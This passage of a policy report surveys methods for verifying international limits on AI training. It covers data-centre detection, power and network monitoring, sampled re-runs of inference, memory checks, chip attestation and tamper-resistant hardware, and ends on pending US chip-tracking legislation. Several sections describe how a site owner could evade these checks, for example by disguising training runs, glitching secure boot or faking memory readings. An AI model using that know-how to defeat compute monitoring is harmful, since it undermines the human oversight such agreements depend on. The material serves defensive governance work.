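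Technical intelligence would add less to a first search. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a training run's heavy traffic stays inside the data centre's own network, so an agency watching the site's internet connection may see very little. Ground sensors can pick up vibrations from cooling equipment, even underground, but someone has to place them near a site already under suspicion. Scher and Thiergart note that agencies already have methods for detecting underground construction, and a detection could give them reason to look more closely at a site.

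Past searches for secret weapons programmes are an imperfect guide to finding undeclared data centres. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* predicts that AI research will be harder to detect than those programmes, because chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint and the research needs relatively few chips. The paper takes some of its methods from a 2004 British inquiry into intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, which the government set up after inspectors failed to find the weapons that intelligence agencies had reported in Iraq.

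Agencies can raise false alarms as well as miss real sites. Baker and colleagues propose combining satellite images with inspections of suspect sites, which could either clear a country of suspicion or confirm a violation. If a country refused inspections, the monitor would have to decide how much to trust the images and informants alone.

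## How can outsiders check what a data centre is computing without changing its chips?

An inspector can count the chips in a suspect data centre but can't see what they are computing. Researchers have concentrated on checking this with equipment that a monitor can add around existing chips: meters on power cables, recorders on network cables, and separate computers that repeat some of the work.

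### Saved training records

Much of this research builds on a scheme proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). A chip's firmware, the basic software built into it, would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in its memory. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. Inspectors would later collect the snapshots from a random sample of chips and ask the developer to match each snapshot to a transcript. Repeating part of the training from the transcript should produce the same weights. A snapshot that matches no transcript would suggest undeclared training.

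The developer would give the inspectors hashes instead of its model or data. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file, but changing even one character of the file changes the hash, so the developer can't alter a transcript after handing over its hash without being detected. Shavit wanted the system to support rules such as limits on a run's total compute, its training data or the finished model's test scores.

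The difficulty was that inspectors would have to trust the chip's firmware, and Shavit warned that many chips already sold lacked the necessary security features. Later designs still use saved records, hashes and random samples, but collect the evidence outside the chip.

### Power readings

Training repeats the same cycle many thousands of times. The chips process a batch of data, work out how each weight should change, exchange results and update the weights. Inference only runs data through the finished model. The steps of the training cycle draw different amounts of power, so a program can learn to tell training from inference using power readings, without access to the code, data or weights.

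The easiest readings to collect come from the chips themselves. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine measurements that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They took readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. An owner who shares these readings reveals very little, but the results hold only if nobody can tamper with the readings. A cloud company checking its tenants can be fairly sure of that, but a rival state checking the owner can't, because the owner's software reports the readings.

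An outside inspector who doesn't trust the data centre's owner can measure the chips' electric current independently. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of workload. Training was easiest to recognise when the chip updated the model's weights, because its power use briefly dipped.

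Both teams used examples to teach a program to recognise training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead taught a program to recognise only permitted work (inference and idling) and to flag everything else. The monitor's designers therefore don't have to predict what forbidden work will look like.

A monitor may have only one power meter for a whole site with thousands of chips. Chips training one model together compute and then exchange results in step, about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, use this rhythm to detect training. Their method tracks the rhythm as it speeds up and slows down, and needs only two meter readings a second. They tested it on simulated power data, not in a real data centre.

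| Test | Where the power is measured | Scale | Training detected | Disguised training detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | In the chip | Up to 8 chips at once | 98% accuracy | 43–87% in the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Cable of one chip | 1 chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88% in the hardest case, at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | Cable of one chip | 1 chip | At least 99.9% of recordings | At least 99.9% of recordings |
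| Kimpson and colleagues | Supply to the whole site | Simulation | At least 96% of five-minute recordings | At least 87% of runs over a day |

Disguising a training run also slows it down or increases the compute it needs. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried cut training speed by 28 to 69%, which would stretch a 72-day run to between 100 and 235 days. In the site-wide simulation, the only disguise that worked well would need roughly two to four times as much compute to train an equally good model, judging by small-scale tests.

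False alarms are a bigger problem at scale than the table suggests. Kimpson's monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on a single chip. At that rate, a data centre with 20,000 chips would produce about 2,300 false alarms an hour. A large training run should set off thousands of alarms at once, so a monitor might be able to ignore scattered ones. A test on one chip can't show how well that would work.

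Kimpson's method also needs a clean recording of the permitted work. When the recording left out a permitted activity, the monitor raised the alarm almost the whole time that activity ran, which made the mistake obvious. A contaminated recording is more dangerous because the monitor may miss training without any warning. Whoever runs the check would therefore have to supervise the recording closely.

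Power readings are much worse at showing how much computing took place, which is what a compute threshold requires. The total energy a site uses is the sum of three parts:

energy = (declared operations × energy per operation) + (hidden operations × energy per operation) + overhead

A power meter measures only total energy use, and the energy per operation varies with how the chip does the work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this variation on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, a power record could not rule out hidden computing equal to 116% of the chips' declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because a chip's capacity depends on the number format it uses. In a more realistic test, at least 41% could still be hidden. When the monitor could also re-run the declared work and impose further restrictions, the most that could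 be hidden fell to 5.9%.

At full speed, the data centre with 20,000 H100s could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year. If the same percentages applied there, a 41% gap would be enough for five forbidden runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, and a 5.9% gap for about three-quarters of one. So inspectors may be able to tell from a power meter that training is taking place, but they would need other checks as well to enforce a limit on compute.

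### Network taps

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. For optical fibre, the tap can be as simple as two glass strands fused together so that the light splits between them. Telecoms companies and stock exchanges already use taps. Deutsche Börse records trading traffic in Frankfurt with 60 tapping devices, according to *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit.

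A monitor could tap two kinds of link in an AI data centre. The outer links carry users' questions, the model's answers, and files. The internal network carries the numbers that chips exchange as they work together, and this traffic is far heavier. A group of a few hundred chips can run a model for users without using other chips, so a tap on the group's outer link would record every question and answer. A large training run uses many more chips, so the monitor would have to put taps around the whole cluster or record at least a sample of the internal traffic.

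To protect the owner's secrets, the tap would send the monitor only hashes of the traffic, which show nothing about its content. Once the monitor has the hashes, the owner can't leave out an answer or replace it with another. The owner has to keep the original traffic, or be able to reproduce it exactly, and reveal selected parts when the monitor asks.

Taps have no detection rate of their own, because someone has to interpret what they record. The open questions are about engineering. Cankaya asks whether simple optical splitters work at the speeds of the internal networks, what the traffic at the outer links consists of, and how to install and power the taps securely.

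### Re-running a sample

Suppose a tap has recorded a million answers, and the owner says that one approved model produced them all. The monitor can check this by giving the same questions to the same model on a computer it trusts. It needs to repeat only a random sample, and the arithmetic is the same as for spot checks on registered chips. If a share *f* of the answers did not come from the declared work, and the monitor re-runs *n* answers, the chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Cankaya's paper works out the chances for several sample sizes:

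| Answers re-run | Chance of catching a 1% share | Chance of catching a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

The formula doesn't include the total number of answers, so 300 samples are as informative about a billion answers as about a million. Larger violations are also easier to catch. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 20% of a year's chip-hours at the site with 20,000 H100s. If the owner had declared that time as chatbot traffic, a monitor who checked 14 randomly chosen chip-hours would have a better than 95% chance of finding a false record.

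Spot checks, like a chip registry, can't reveal what the owner has left out of the records, which is why the tap matters. If 1% of the records were false and a re-run exposed a false record only half the time, the monitor would need about 600 samples instead of 300 for a 95% chance of catching at least one.

Re-running takes fairly little computing. A model produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but the monitor already has the finished answer and can process all its tokens together. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that this is typically three to five times as fast. Repeating 1% of a site's answers would therefore take about 0.2 to 0.3% of the original computing.

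For the owner, the main drawback of re-running is the risk to secrecy. It requires more sensitive material than any other method that uses equipment instead of people: the weights, the users' questions, the answers and details of the software. So the owner will want strict control over the computer that does the re-running.

### Why honest runs differ

Running the same model twice on the same input can give different answers, even when the operator is honest. Computers round their results, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can change the last digit. The order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip is processing at once. A tiny difference can change which token the model chooses, and every later token depends on that choice. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a model received the same request 1,000 times, with random choice switched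 off, and gave 80 different answers.

These differences make simple sampling less powerful. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, more than 98% of tokens matched when the owner and the monitor used the same random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. If exactly 2% of honest tokens didn't match, a sample of 300 tokens from an honest site would contain about six mismatches, and a sample from a site where 1% of tokens were false would contain about nine. An honest site could easily produce nine by chance. To catch the false 1% with 95% probability, while accusing an honest site only 5% of the time, the monitor would need about 2,700 tokens instead of 300.

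Karvonen and colleagues get more information from each token by measuring the size of any mismatch. If rounding caused the mismatch, the monitor's model should have rated the two tokens almost equally. A large gap suggests a different model or different settings. With this measure, 300 tokens were enough to detect almost perfectly whether someone had replaced the declared model with a compressed version. Small changes to the settings were harder to detect when the owner and the monitor used different types of chip. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method to limit the unexplained information in one model's answers to less than 0.5%.

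The differences between runs may also be avoidable. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that they are almost never random. Runs matched in every bit when they used the same chip type, software, weights, division of work among chips and batch size (the number of requests processed together). Of these, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the owner would have to log one extra number for each step. The exceptions came from a few older routines for compressed models, and an agreement could ban those routines.

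The monitor doesn't need the same type of chip. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduced the rounding of four Nvidia chips, mostly in tests of individual parts of a small model with 4 billion parameters. The program also completed one full pass through that model. It is slow, and frontier models are far larger, but reproducing the rounding lets a monitor check for an exact match instead of an approximate one.

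All of these tests re-ran inference. There is less evidence for re-running training, which was Shavit's original aim. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* still lists developing better tests of the code and data in saved training records as an unsolved problem.

### What is in the memory?

A chip can't run a model unless the model's weights are in memory or can be loaded quickly. A memory check uses this to confirm that a machine isn't holding anything undeclared. The monitor fills the machine's memory with random data, which the machine can't compress to make room for something else. The monitor then asks for randomly chosen pieces of that data and times the replies.

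If 10% of the memory held something else, each question would have a 10% chance of hitting missing data, and a monitor who asked 30 questions would have about a 96% chance of finding a gap. The response time shows whether the data are in that machine. According to Cankaya's working paper, a server can read its own main memory in roughly 100 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server adds one or two thousand. In another version of the check, the monitor asks for parts of the data that the owner has declared, such as the weights of an approved model.

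During a memory-wiping check, the owner reveals little beyond the size of the memory but loses working time. Filling the main memory of a group of servers takes tens of minutes, and filling their solid-state drives takes hours. The check also cannot show what the machine did an hour earlier. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's, and describes the first memory-wiping experiments, by the British engineering firm Amodo, as early-stage work.

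### MIRI's design for existing sites

Cankaya's working paper, which MIRI published in June 2026, combines these methods into a system for two rival states in which neither side has to trust a chip supplied by the other. The paper assumes that the owner's government may be helping the owner cheat, and that the monitor's government may be trying to steal the owner's models.

When a chatbot answer leaves the group of chips that produced it, a tap copies it along with all the other traffic and calculates hashes. An optical splitter sends the hashes to both the data centre's owner and the monitor. The owner recalculates them to check that the tap has sent out nothing else, then stores the original traffic with a note of what it contains. Weeks later, the monitor might pick the hash covering that answer at random and ask to see the original traffic.

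The answer then goes to a sealed audit room inside the owner's data centre. The room holds at least three separate computers, one trusted by the owner, one by the monitor and one by a third party. Each checks the data against the hash, re-runs the computation and tests whether the computation followed the rules, for example by using an approved model. The result leaves the room only if it is the same on every computer, and it can be as short as "no problem found". If the owner can't produce the data, it fails the check. If the re-run doesn't match or the computers' results differ, the two sides have to investigate.

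The two sides have to jointly inspect only simple equipment that contains no computer logic, such as optical splitters and devices that let light through in one direction. For everything else, each side trusts its own computer, and the two sides compare outputs. But the design depends heavily on physical security, and people, cameras and sensors would have to watch the site continuously to make sure no data bypassed the taps.

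Cankaya wants the equipment to take weeks or months to deploy and to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. For a $3 million rack, those limits are $300,000 and $30,000. These are design targets, not measurements, and Cankaya calls the paper a working draft, published partly so that experts would point out its mistakes. Open questions include how to tell cheating from an innocent fault quickly enough that false alarms don't destroy the agreement.

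In the longer term, zero-knowledge proofs could replace the audit room. They let the owner prove mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the data. The method is still slow. One system took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. Proving 300 such samples would take the same chip about 67 hours, which is practical for a model of that size but not yet for the largest ones.

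### Six layers, or a neutral data centre

MIRI's system would still have weak points, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the 2025 report by Baker and colleagues, recommends using several methods that don't share the same ones. It describes six layers, each of which could in principle verify an agreement by itself:

| Layer | What the monitor relies on | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
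| Security features in chips | Records signed by the chip | Untrusted suppliers, unsolved security problems |
| Network taps | Data exchanged between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware near the chips |
| Power meters and other sensors | Re-run work that adds up to the measured total | Needs separate trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblowers | Staff who report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
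| Interviews | Inconsistent accounts from staff | Some people lie well |
| Intelligence agencies | Informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Hard to show the evidence to third parties |

Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If three layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, and failed independently, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 87.5%. A common flaw, such as an insecure chip used in both the tap and the audit computer, would reduce that benefit. Baker and colleagues think the three layers that depend on people are the closest to ready. They expect that cheats could get around the other three until researchers make substantial progress.

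Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a two-part scheme in *Verification for International AI Governance*. The first part is single-purpose equipment in each data centre that produces hashes of what the chips are doing. This equipment could tap the network or use the confidential computing features of recent chips. The second part is a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. The original data centre's owner would send encrypted data to the neutral centre, where computers would test the data without showing it to either side.

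This differs from MIRI's plan in where confidential data is kept. Harack and colleagues would have to secure only one audit site very well, but confidential data would leave the owner's premises. Cankaya would keep even encrypted data on the premises, which would require an audit room in every monitored data centre. A military user would probably prefer Cankaya's plan, but secrets could leak from more places if there were more audit rooms.

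Harack and colleagues estimate that states could verify rules on data centre computing "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. They think companies could design, build and install the equipment outside the chips in as little as several months. But their summary table lists such rules as not verifiable today and verifiable after five years of serious effort, which would be the end of 2031 if the effort began now. A system could be ready by 2028 only if work started early and matched their shorter estimates.

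### Inspectors inside the companies

In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) of the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, argue that governments don't need to wait for any of this equipment. Under their alternative, whole-lab inspection, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could walk around the offices and data centres, question staff, and read internal messages, code, work logs and records of how the company uses its chips.

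AI companies already keep their own records of most of what their data centres compute, so inspectors would mainly need permission to read them. They could use AI systems to search the records for possible violations. Choussat and Khoja argue that this would make it possible to enforce detailed rules, such as a ban on AI systems that develop their successors without human involvement. Power meters can't be used to enforce such a ban, because automated research and permitted research may use the same chips in the same way. Inspectors would still need chip sales records, satellite images and electricity data to rule out a secret project elsewhere.

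Inspectors from a rival state might learn almost everything, but Choussat and Khoja argue that a determined state could steal nearly all of it anyway. Staff move between companies and talk, spies can bribe or threaten them, and hackers can break into the networks. Choussat and Khoja also point out that American and Russian inspectors counted nuclear warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades.

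Neither answer fully meets the objection. An inspector with access to the code would certainly see it, whereas theft is uncertain and usually incomplete. The country that was ahead would also reveal more than it learned. The nuclear comparison is imperfect too, because counting a warhead doesn't show how to build one. When arms control researchers wanted to measure the warheads themselves, they designed devices that analysed the readings and showed inspectors only whether a warhead had passed. Cankaya cites these devices as a model for the audit room.

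Harack and colleagues judge that checks based on people are too unreliable, and too risky for security, for an agreement to rely on them alone. But they accept that states could set up such checks comparatively quickly and run them alongside technical ones. Supplementing technical checks in this way seems the most plausible use of inspectors before 2028. A government that regulates its own companies has less reason to worry about secrets and could start sooner. Two rival states would have to fear AI enough to accept the loss of secrets.

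### How mature are the methods?

The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of large-scale tests. Researchers have tested power readings on at most eight chips at a time, and have tested re-running computations mostly on models with 30 billion parameters or fewer. Nobody has yet reported a trial of a complete monitoring system in a working AI data centre.

Two companies are building larger prototypes, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo is combining network taps with Karvonen and colleagues' re-running method on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team is trying to break it. That team decides what to test and publishes its results, including the failures, whereas most accuracy figures so far come from researchers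 who designed both the check and the disguises they tested it against. Amodo's account gives no results from either prototype.

Cankaya thinks a shortage of people and disagreement about what to build are holding the field back. The remaining tasks range from ordinary engineering, such as building a tap that calculates hashes at full network speed without any software, to questions that only governments can settle, such as who guards the audit room and what happens after a failed check.

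## What could be built into chips in time for 2028?

A monitoring feature built into a chip goes wherever the chip goes, so it doesn't need the extra equipment at every site that outside checks do. AI chips already have some of the security features that monitoring would need, mainly because cloud customers want to keep their models and data secret. What manufacturers could add by 2028 depends on whether the addition needs a new chip, a new circuit board or only new firmware.

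### What current chips can prove

Nvidia fuses secret keys into each H100 at the factory, as Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. When the chip starts, a check called secure boot ensures it runs only firmware Nvidia has signed. The chip can then sign a report of its identity and firmware, called an attestation. It also has a protected mode, called confidential computing, in which the hardware isolates code and data so that even the machine's owner can't easily read or change them.

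Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists this mode for the Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations. Hopper chips can therefore produce attestations, even though Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service offers attestation only for Blackwell and newer chips. The generations differ in how much of the machine the protection covers:

| Nvidia system | What the protected mode covers | What an outsider could check |
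|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | A single chip, with a suitable AMD or Intel processor beside it | That a genuine chip loaded particular firmware and software |
| Blackwell with a Grace processor | The AI chip, but not the Grace processor | That the AI chip is genuine and has approved firmware |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 AI chips, 36 ordinary processors and the links between them | What a whole rack loaded |

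In *Inside the NVIDIA Vera Rubin Platform*, Nvidia confirms that Grace does not support confidential computing and that its successor, Vera, does. VentureBeat describes the Vera Rubin rack as the first to extend this protection to all its processors and links. A cluster of 20,000 Rubin chips would fill about 278 racks, so a monitor would have to combine many attestations to cover one training run. The network cards that connect the racks can also encrypt traffic and attest to their own firmware.

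Not every operator uses the protected mode. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists 11 cloud companies that are adopting the mode, but Microsoft is the only hyperscaler among them. Amazon has its own system, Nitro, which uses network cards to keep customers' work separate.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) reports that two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are using attestation to document how developers train their models. The hardware uses its keys to sign a record of the software and data that a machine loads. An auditor who receives the full logs can check them against the signatures. But the owner can still run other software outside the protected mode, and the signed record won't include that work.

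A monitor would therefore need attestations for most of a site's chip-hours. In the earlier example of 20,000 H100s, the attestations would have to cover more than 80% of the year's chip-hours to rule out even one forbidden run.

### What researchers want to add

Many plans for an AI agreement depend on hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features that report on or restrict a chip's use. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four include verification features on the chip, four include kill switches, and five include limits on the links between chips.

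The simplest addition is a usage meter. The H100 already has counters for its operations, memory use, network traffic and power, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and they are accessible through firmware. Ansari therefore considers them the weakest kind of meter against a dishonest owner. A stronger meter would need its own protected circuits.

A second proposal would allow fast links only within an approved group of chips. Chips in an H100 group can exchange up to 900 gigabytes a second, but under one version of the rule they could exchange less than 1 gigabyte a second with chips outside the group. This should slow a large training run, which normally needs constant communication, but new training methods need much less. The chips training INTELLECT-1 exchanged results only once every 38 minutes, and start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary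 internet connections.

Expiring licences would let a regulator or manufacturer restrict a chip after its sale. In one design, thousands of small circuits across the chip each control an essential function. Each circuit produces a random number, and the regulator returns a signed licence for that number with a fixed allowance of computation. The allowance shrinks as the chip works, and when it reaches zero, the circuit shuts off its function. In a milder version from the US research institute RAND, an unlicensed chip would keep running at 1% of its normal speed.

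*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining these functions in one device, called a flexHEG. A small "guarantee processor" would sit between the AI chip and the rest of the data centre and check everything that goes in and out. A sealed enclosure would protect both. If somebody tried to open it, sensors would trigger the deletion of the secret keys, and could also disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses. The parties to an agreement could change the rules through software updates, without replacing the hardware.

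### Counting a training run step by step

A meter on one chip can't measure a training run that uses thousands. Petrie and Aarne describe how guarantee processors could work out the total between them:

1. The operator switches every chip off and on again to clear its memory.
2. Each guarantee processor creates a new identifier for its chip and sets the count to zero.
3. As the chip works, the guarantee processor adds up its operations.
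4. When the chip sends data to another chip, its guarantee processor attaches a log of every chip that has contributed so far, with a count for each.
5. The receiving guarantee processor adds any new chips to its own log. For chips already listed, it keeps the higher count.
6. When the finished model leaves the cluster, a guarantee processor signs a certificate of the operations behind it.

Keeping a separate count for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If B reported only a total of 3,000, A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. The log instead lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. Even for a million chips, the log would take only about 30 megabytes.

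A developer could try to cheat by taking a half-trained model out of the cluster and bringing it back as "training data" with a compute count of zero. To prevent this, an auditor could inspect incoming data, or the guarantee processors could accept only data that an auditor had registered at least three months earlier. If each run were limited to 10²⁶ FLOP, reaching 10²⁷ would then take ten runs, and the nine waits between them would add up to more than two years.

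The count also has to be right on each chip. A guarantee processor could repeat a random part of the work and compare its answers with the chip's. It would need about 0.5% of a Blackwell chip's computing power to keep up with one of the chip's 192 computing units.

### How ready are these mechanisms?

Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms in April 2026 and rated them on a four-point scale. The list includes measures outside the chip, such as inspections and export controls. Six mechanisms have versions at two levels of readiness, so the summary has 26 entries:

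| Rating | Meaning | Entries | Mechanisms, by their most advanced version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | 8 | 8 |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | 7 | 5 |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | 8 | 6 |
| Speculative | No clear way to build it | 3 | 1 |

The eight deployable mechanisms include cloud companies' records, power monitoring and inspections, and none is a new feature built into a chip. Software location checks and commercial attestation are near-term. Tamper-resistant meters, flexHEGs and off-switches require R&D, and link limits built into the chip are among the speculative mechanisms. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature.

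These ratings are one author's reading of published work, so secret projects at chip companies may be further along. Ansari placed workload attestation under R&D partly because Nvidia's protected mode didn't yet work across several chips. It now does on Vera Rubin, so that rating looks too pessimistic, although protection against physical attack is still missing.

### What could ship in 2027 and 2028?

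One engineer, drawing partly on conversations with semiconductor companies, estimates that changing the chip itself takes more than two years. Adding a simple processor to the circuit board could take a few months, and changing the firmware could take between a few weeks and two months. Petrie and Aarne guess that changing all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and a study that Ansari cites gives 18 months to four years for a chip change.

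Nvidia's roadmap has Rubin in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware. Rubin is on time. Nvidia reported in November that Rubin racks were shipping and already running at CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nebius, according to the Chinese technology site 钛媒体 (*英伟达称Vera Rubin NVL72已开始出货，创公司史上最快产品爬坡纪录*). Supply-chain sources in 凤凰网's *英伟达加速推进下代芯片架构* (2026) expect Feynman in the second half of 2028.

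Comparing the schedule with the lead times gives these dates:

| Change | Lead time | Ready if work starts in January 2027 | Where it could appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Weeks to two months | By March 2027 | Rubin, and possibly chips already sold |
| Simple board addition | A few months | Mid-2027 | Later Rubin systems and Rubin Ultra |
| Secure add-on processor | Under two years, by Scher and Thiergart's estimate | By the end of 2028 | Existing chips, if it fits |
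| New circuits in the chip | More than two years | 2029 or later | Probably the generation after Feynman |

So in 2027 Nvidia could ship firmware that turns the existing counters into a basic usage meter or requires a licence. The new code could run on the 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors that Nvidia's chips reportedly contain, some of which have access to the whole chip. A simple addition to the board could follow later that year. In the engineer's example, a processor on the board would hash the weights as they enter the chip. Thousands of different versions might be normal for inference, but far more would suggest that the chip was training a model.

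In 2028, Feynman's boards could include a more capable processor, and secure add-ons might be ready for older machines. New circuits inside the Feynman chip itself are much less likely. If the lead time is two years, work on new circuits for a chip due in late 2028 would have needed to begin by late 2026. Feynman could still have them if Nvidia has already started, or if the shortest estimates of the lead time prove right.

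Delays to Nvidia's products could also leave more time to add monitoring features before customers receive the machines. James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, reported that circuit board problems had pushed back a larger rack from 2027. Nvidia insisted that its roadmap was intact, but Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, noted that the company didn't address the rack. More recently, the bank Nomura cut its estimate of Rubin deliveries in 2026 to 1.63 million units and moved more of them into 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion*.

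All these dates assume that engineers already know what to build. When Ansari wrote, nobody had built a flexHEG or the proposed off-switch and tested it against physical attacks. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne hoped to have flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, but Petrie and colleagues warned that strong physical security and sophisticated checks could take several years. A basic meter therefore seems realistic by 2028, but large-scale production of complete flexHEGs does not.

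### Objections and replies

A state that owns the chips can take them apart in a laboratory, and Petrie and Aarne think state attackers could probably defeat even the best current enclosures. An enclosure for AI chips also has to release up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip, and any opening for air or coolant gives an attacker a possible way in. A cheaper attack is to change the voltage suddenly during secure boot, which can make a chip without the right protection accept unauthorised firmware.

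Ansari replies that a seal doesn't have to be unbreakable if breaking it leaves evidence. A large secret training run would require a state to tamper with thousands of chips, so inspectors could detect it by examining a random sample. This argument is convincing for attacks that work on one chip at a time, provided inspectors can reach the chips. It doesn't help against a flaw shared by every chip, such as one hidden in the design before manufacture, which Ansari considers the more serious threat from states.

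Buyers may also reject the technology for fear of such flaws. A foreign government may suspect that the new circuits let the United States spy on its chips or switch them off. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the guarantee processor's design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. They also suggest using three processors from different makers and acting only when at least two agree. Several governments would have to approve each update, so no single government could change the rules. Petrie and colleagues add that a version used only for verification could not disable anything.

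These safeguards would take time to build, and most wouldn't apply to what could ship in 2027. A firmware meter would run on Nvidia's own circuits, whose design is secret, and would need Nvidia's signature. It would suit the US government much better than China.

Cost looks like a smaller problem. Petrie and Aarne guess that data centre owners would accept a cost increase of 1 to 2% in typical cases ($30,000 to $60,000 for a $3 million rack), 5% if regulations required it ($150,000) and 20% if political leaders were strongly committed ($600,000). The off-switch design would use 10,000 circuits of 40,000 transistors each, which equals 0.5% of the transistors in an H100. Ansari doubts that such small circuits could resist attack, but even circuits three times as large would use only 1.5% of the chip's transistors.

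False alarms could cost more than the hardware, because the owner would lose a working chip if a faulty sensor triggered the fuses. Sealing several chips together would make the enclosure easier to design, but one failed part could then disable the whole group. An enclosure that only records tampering would avoid accidental destruction, but an owner who broke the seal could keep using the chips until an inspector noticed.

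The hardest objection to answer by 2028 is that many chips would be outside the scheme. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that older chips will run for years with limited guarantees or none. Huawei and other makers might refuse to take part, and a state could leave an agreement by making chips without the new features.

Petrie and Aarne propose putting the guarantee processor in the network card, which operators can replace without changing the AI chip. Amazon already uses its own cards in Nvidia racks. The approach could also work with a Huawei chip, because designing the card requires little knowledge of the chip's internals. But traffic that stays within a rack doesn't pass through the card, so the card would also have to read the chips' memory. A sophisticated owner might be able to fake those readings. For chips that can't take such a card, a monitor would have to rely on equipment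 outside the machine.

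## What do governments require, and what might they accept?

Governments have to require software that reports a chip's location, because smugglers won't install it voluntarily. The US Congress is close to requiring this for chips sold abroad. Laws in the United States, the European Union and China already produce some information about AI compute, but mostly as a by-product of regulating energy, exports or model safety.

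### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make companies check that advanced AI chips sold abroad have not gone to China or other restricted countries. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026. Its supporters then attached it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, which almost always becomes law. By July, the Senate's version was due to include it, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Senator Banks's office, 2026).

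The negotiated text of the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is dated 8 December. It includes the Chip Security Act and two related bills, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Of the related bills, the AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would push US allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment.

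Congress had not passed the negotiated bill by 9 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote within days. The Senate would also have to approve the bill, and the president would have to sign it. The House passed an earlier version in July by only 216 votes to 212. Most Democrats opposed that version because of the war in Iran, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026), so the close vote is weak evidence of how much support chip tracking has.

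Support for the chip measures grew quickly this autumn. In 2025, Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, backed by the White House, that got a similar measure removed from the defence bill. This year, lawmakers learned of a relationship between Jensen Huang and a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company with 50,000 missing chips. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved the three bills shortly before leading a public hearing with Huang.

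### Which chips, and which checks?

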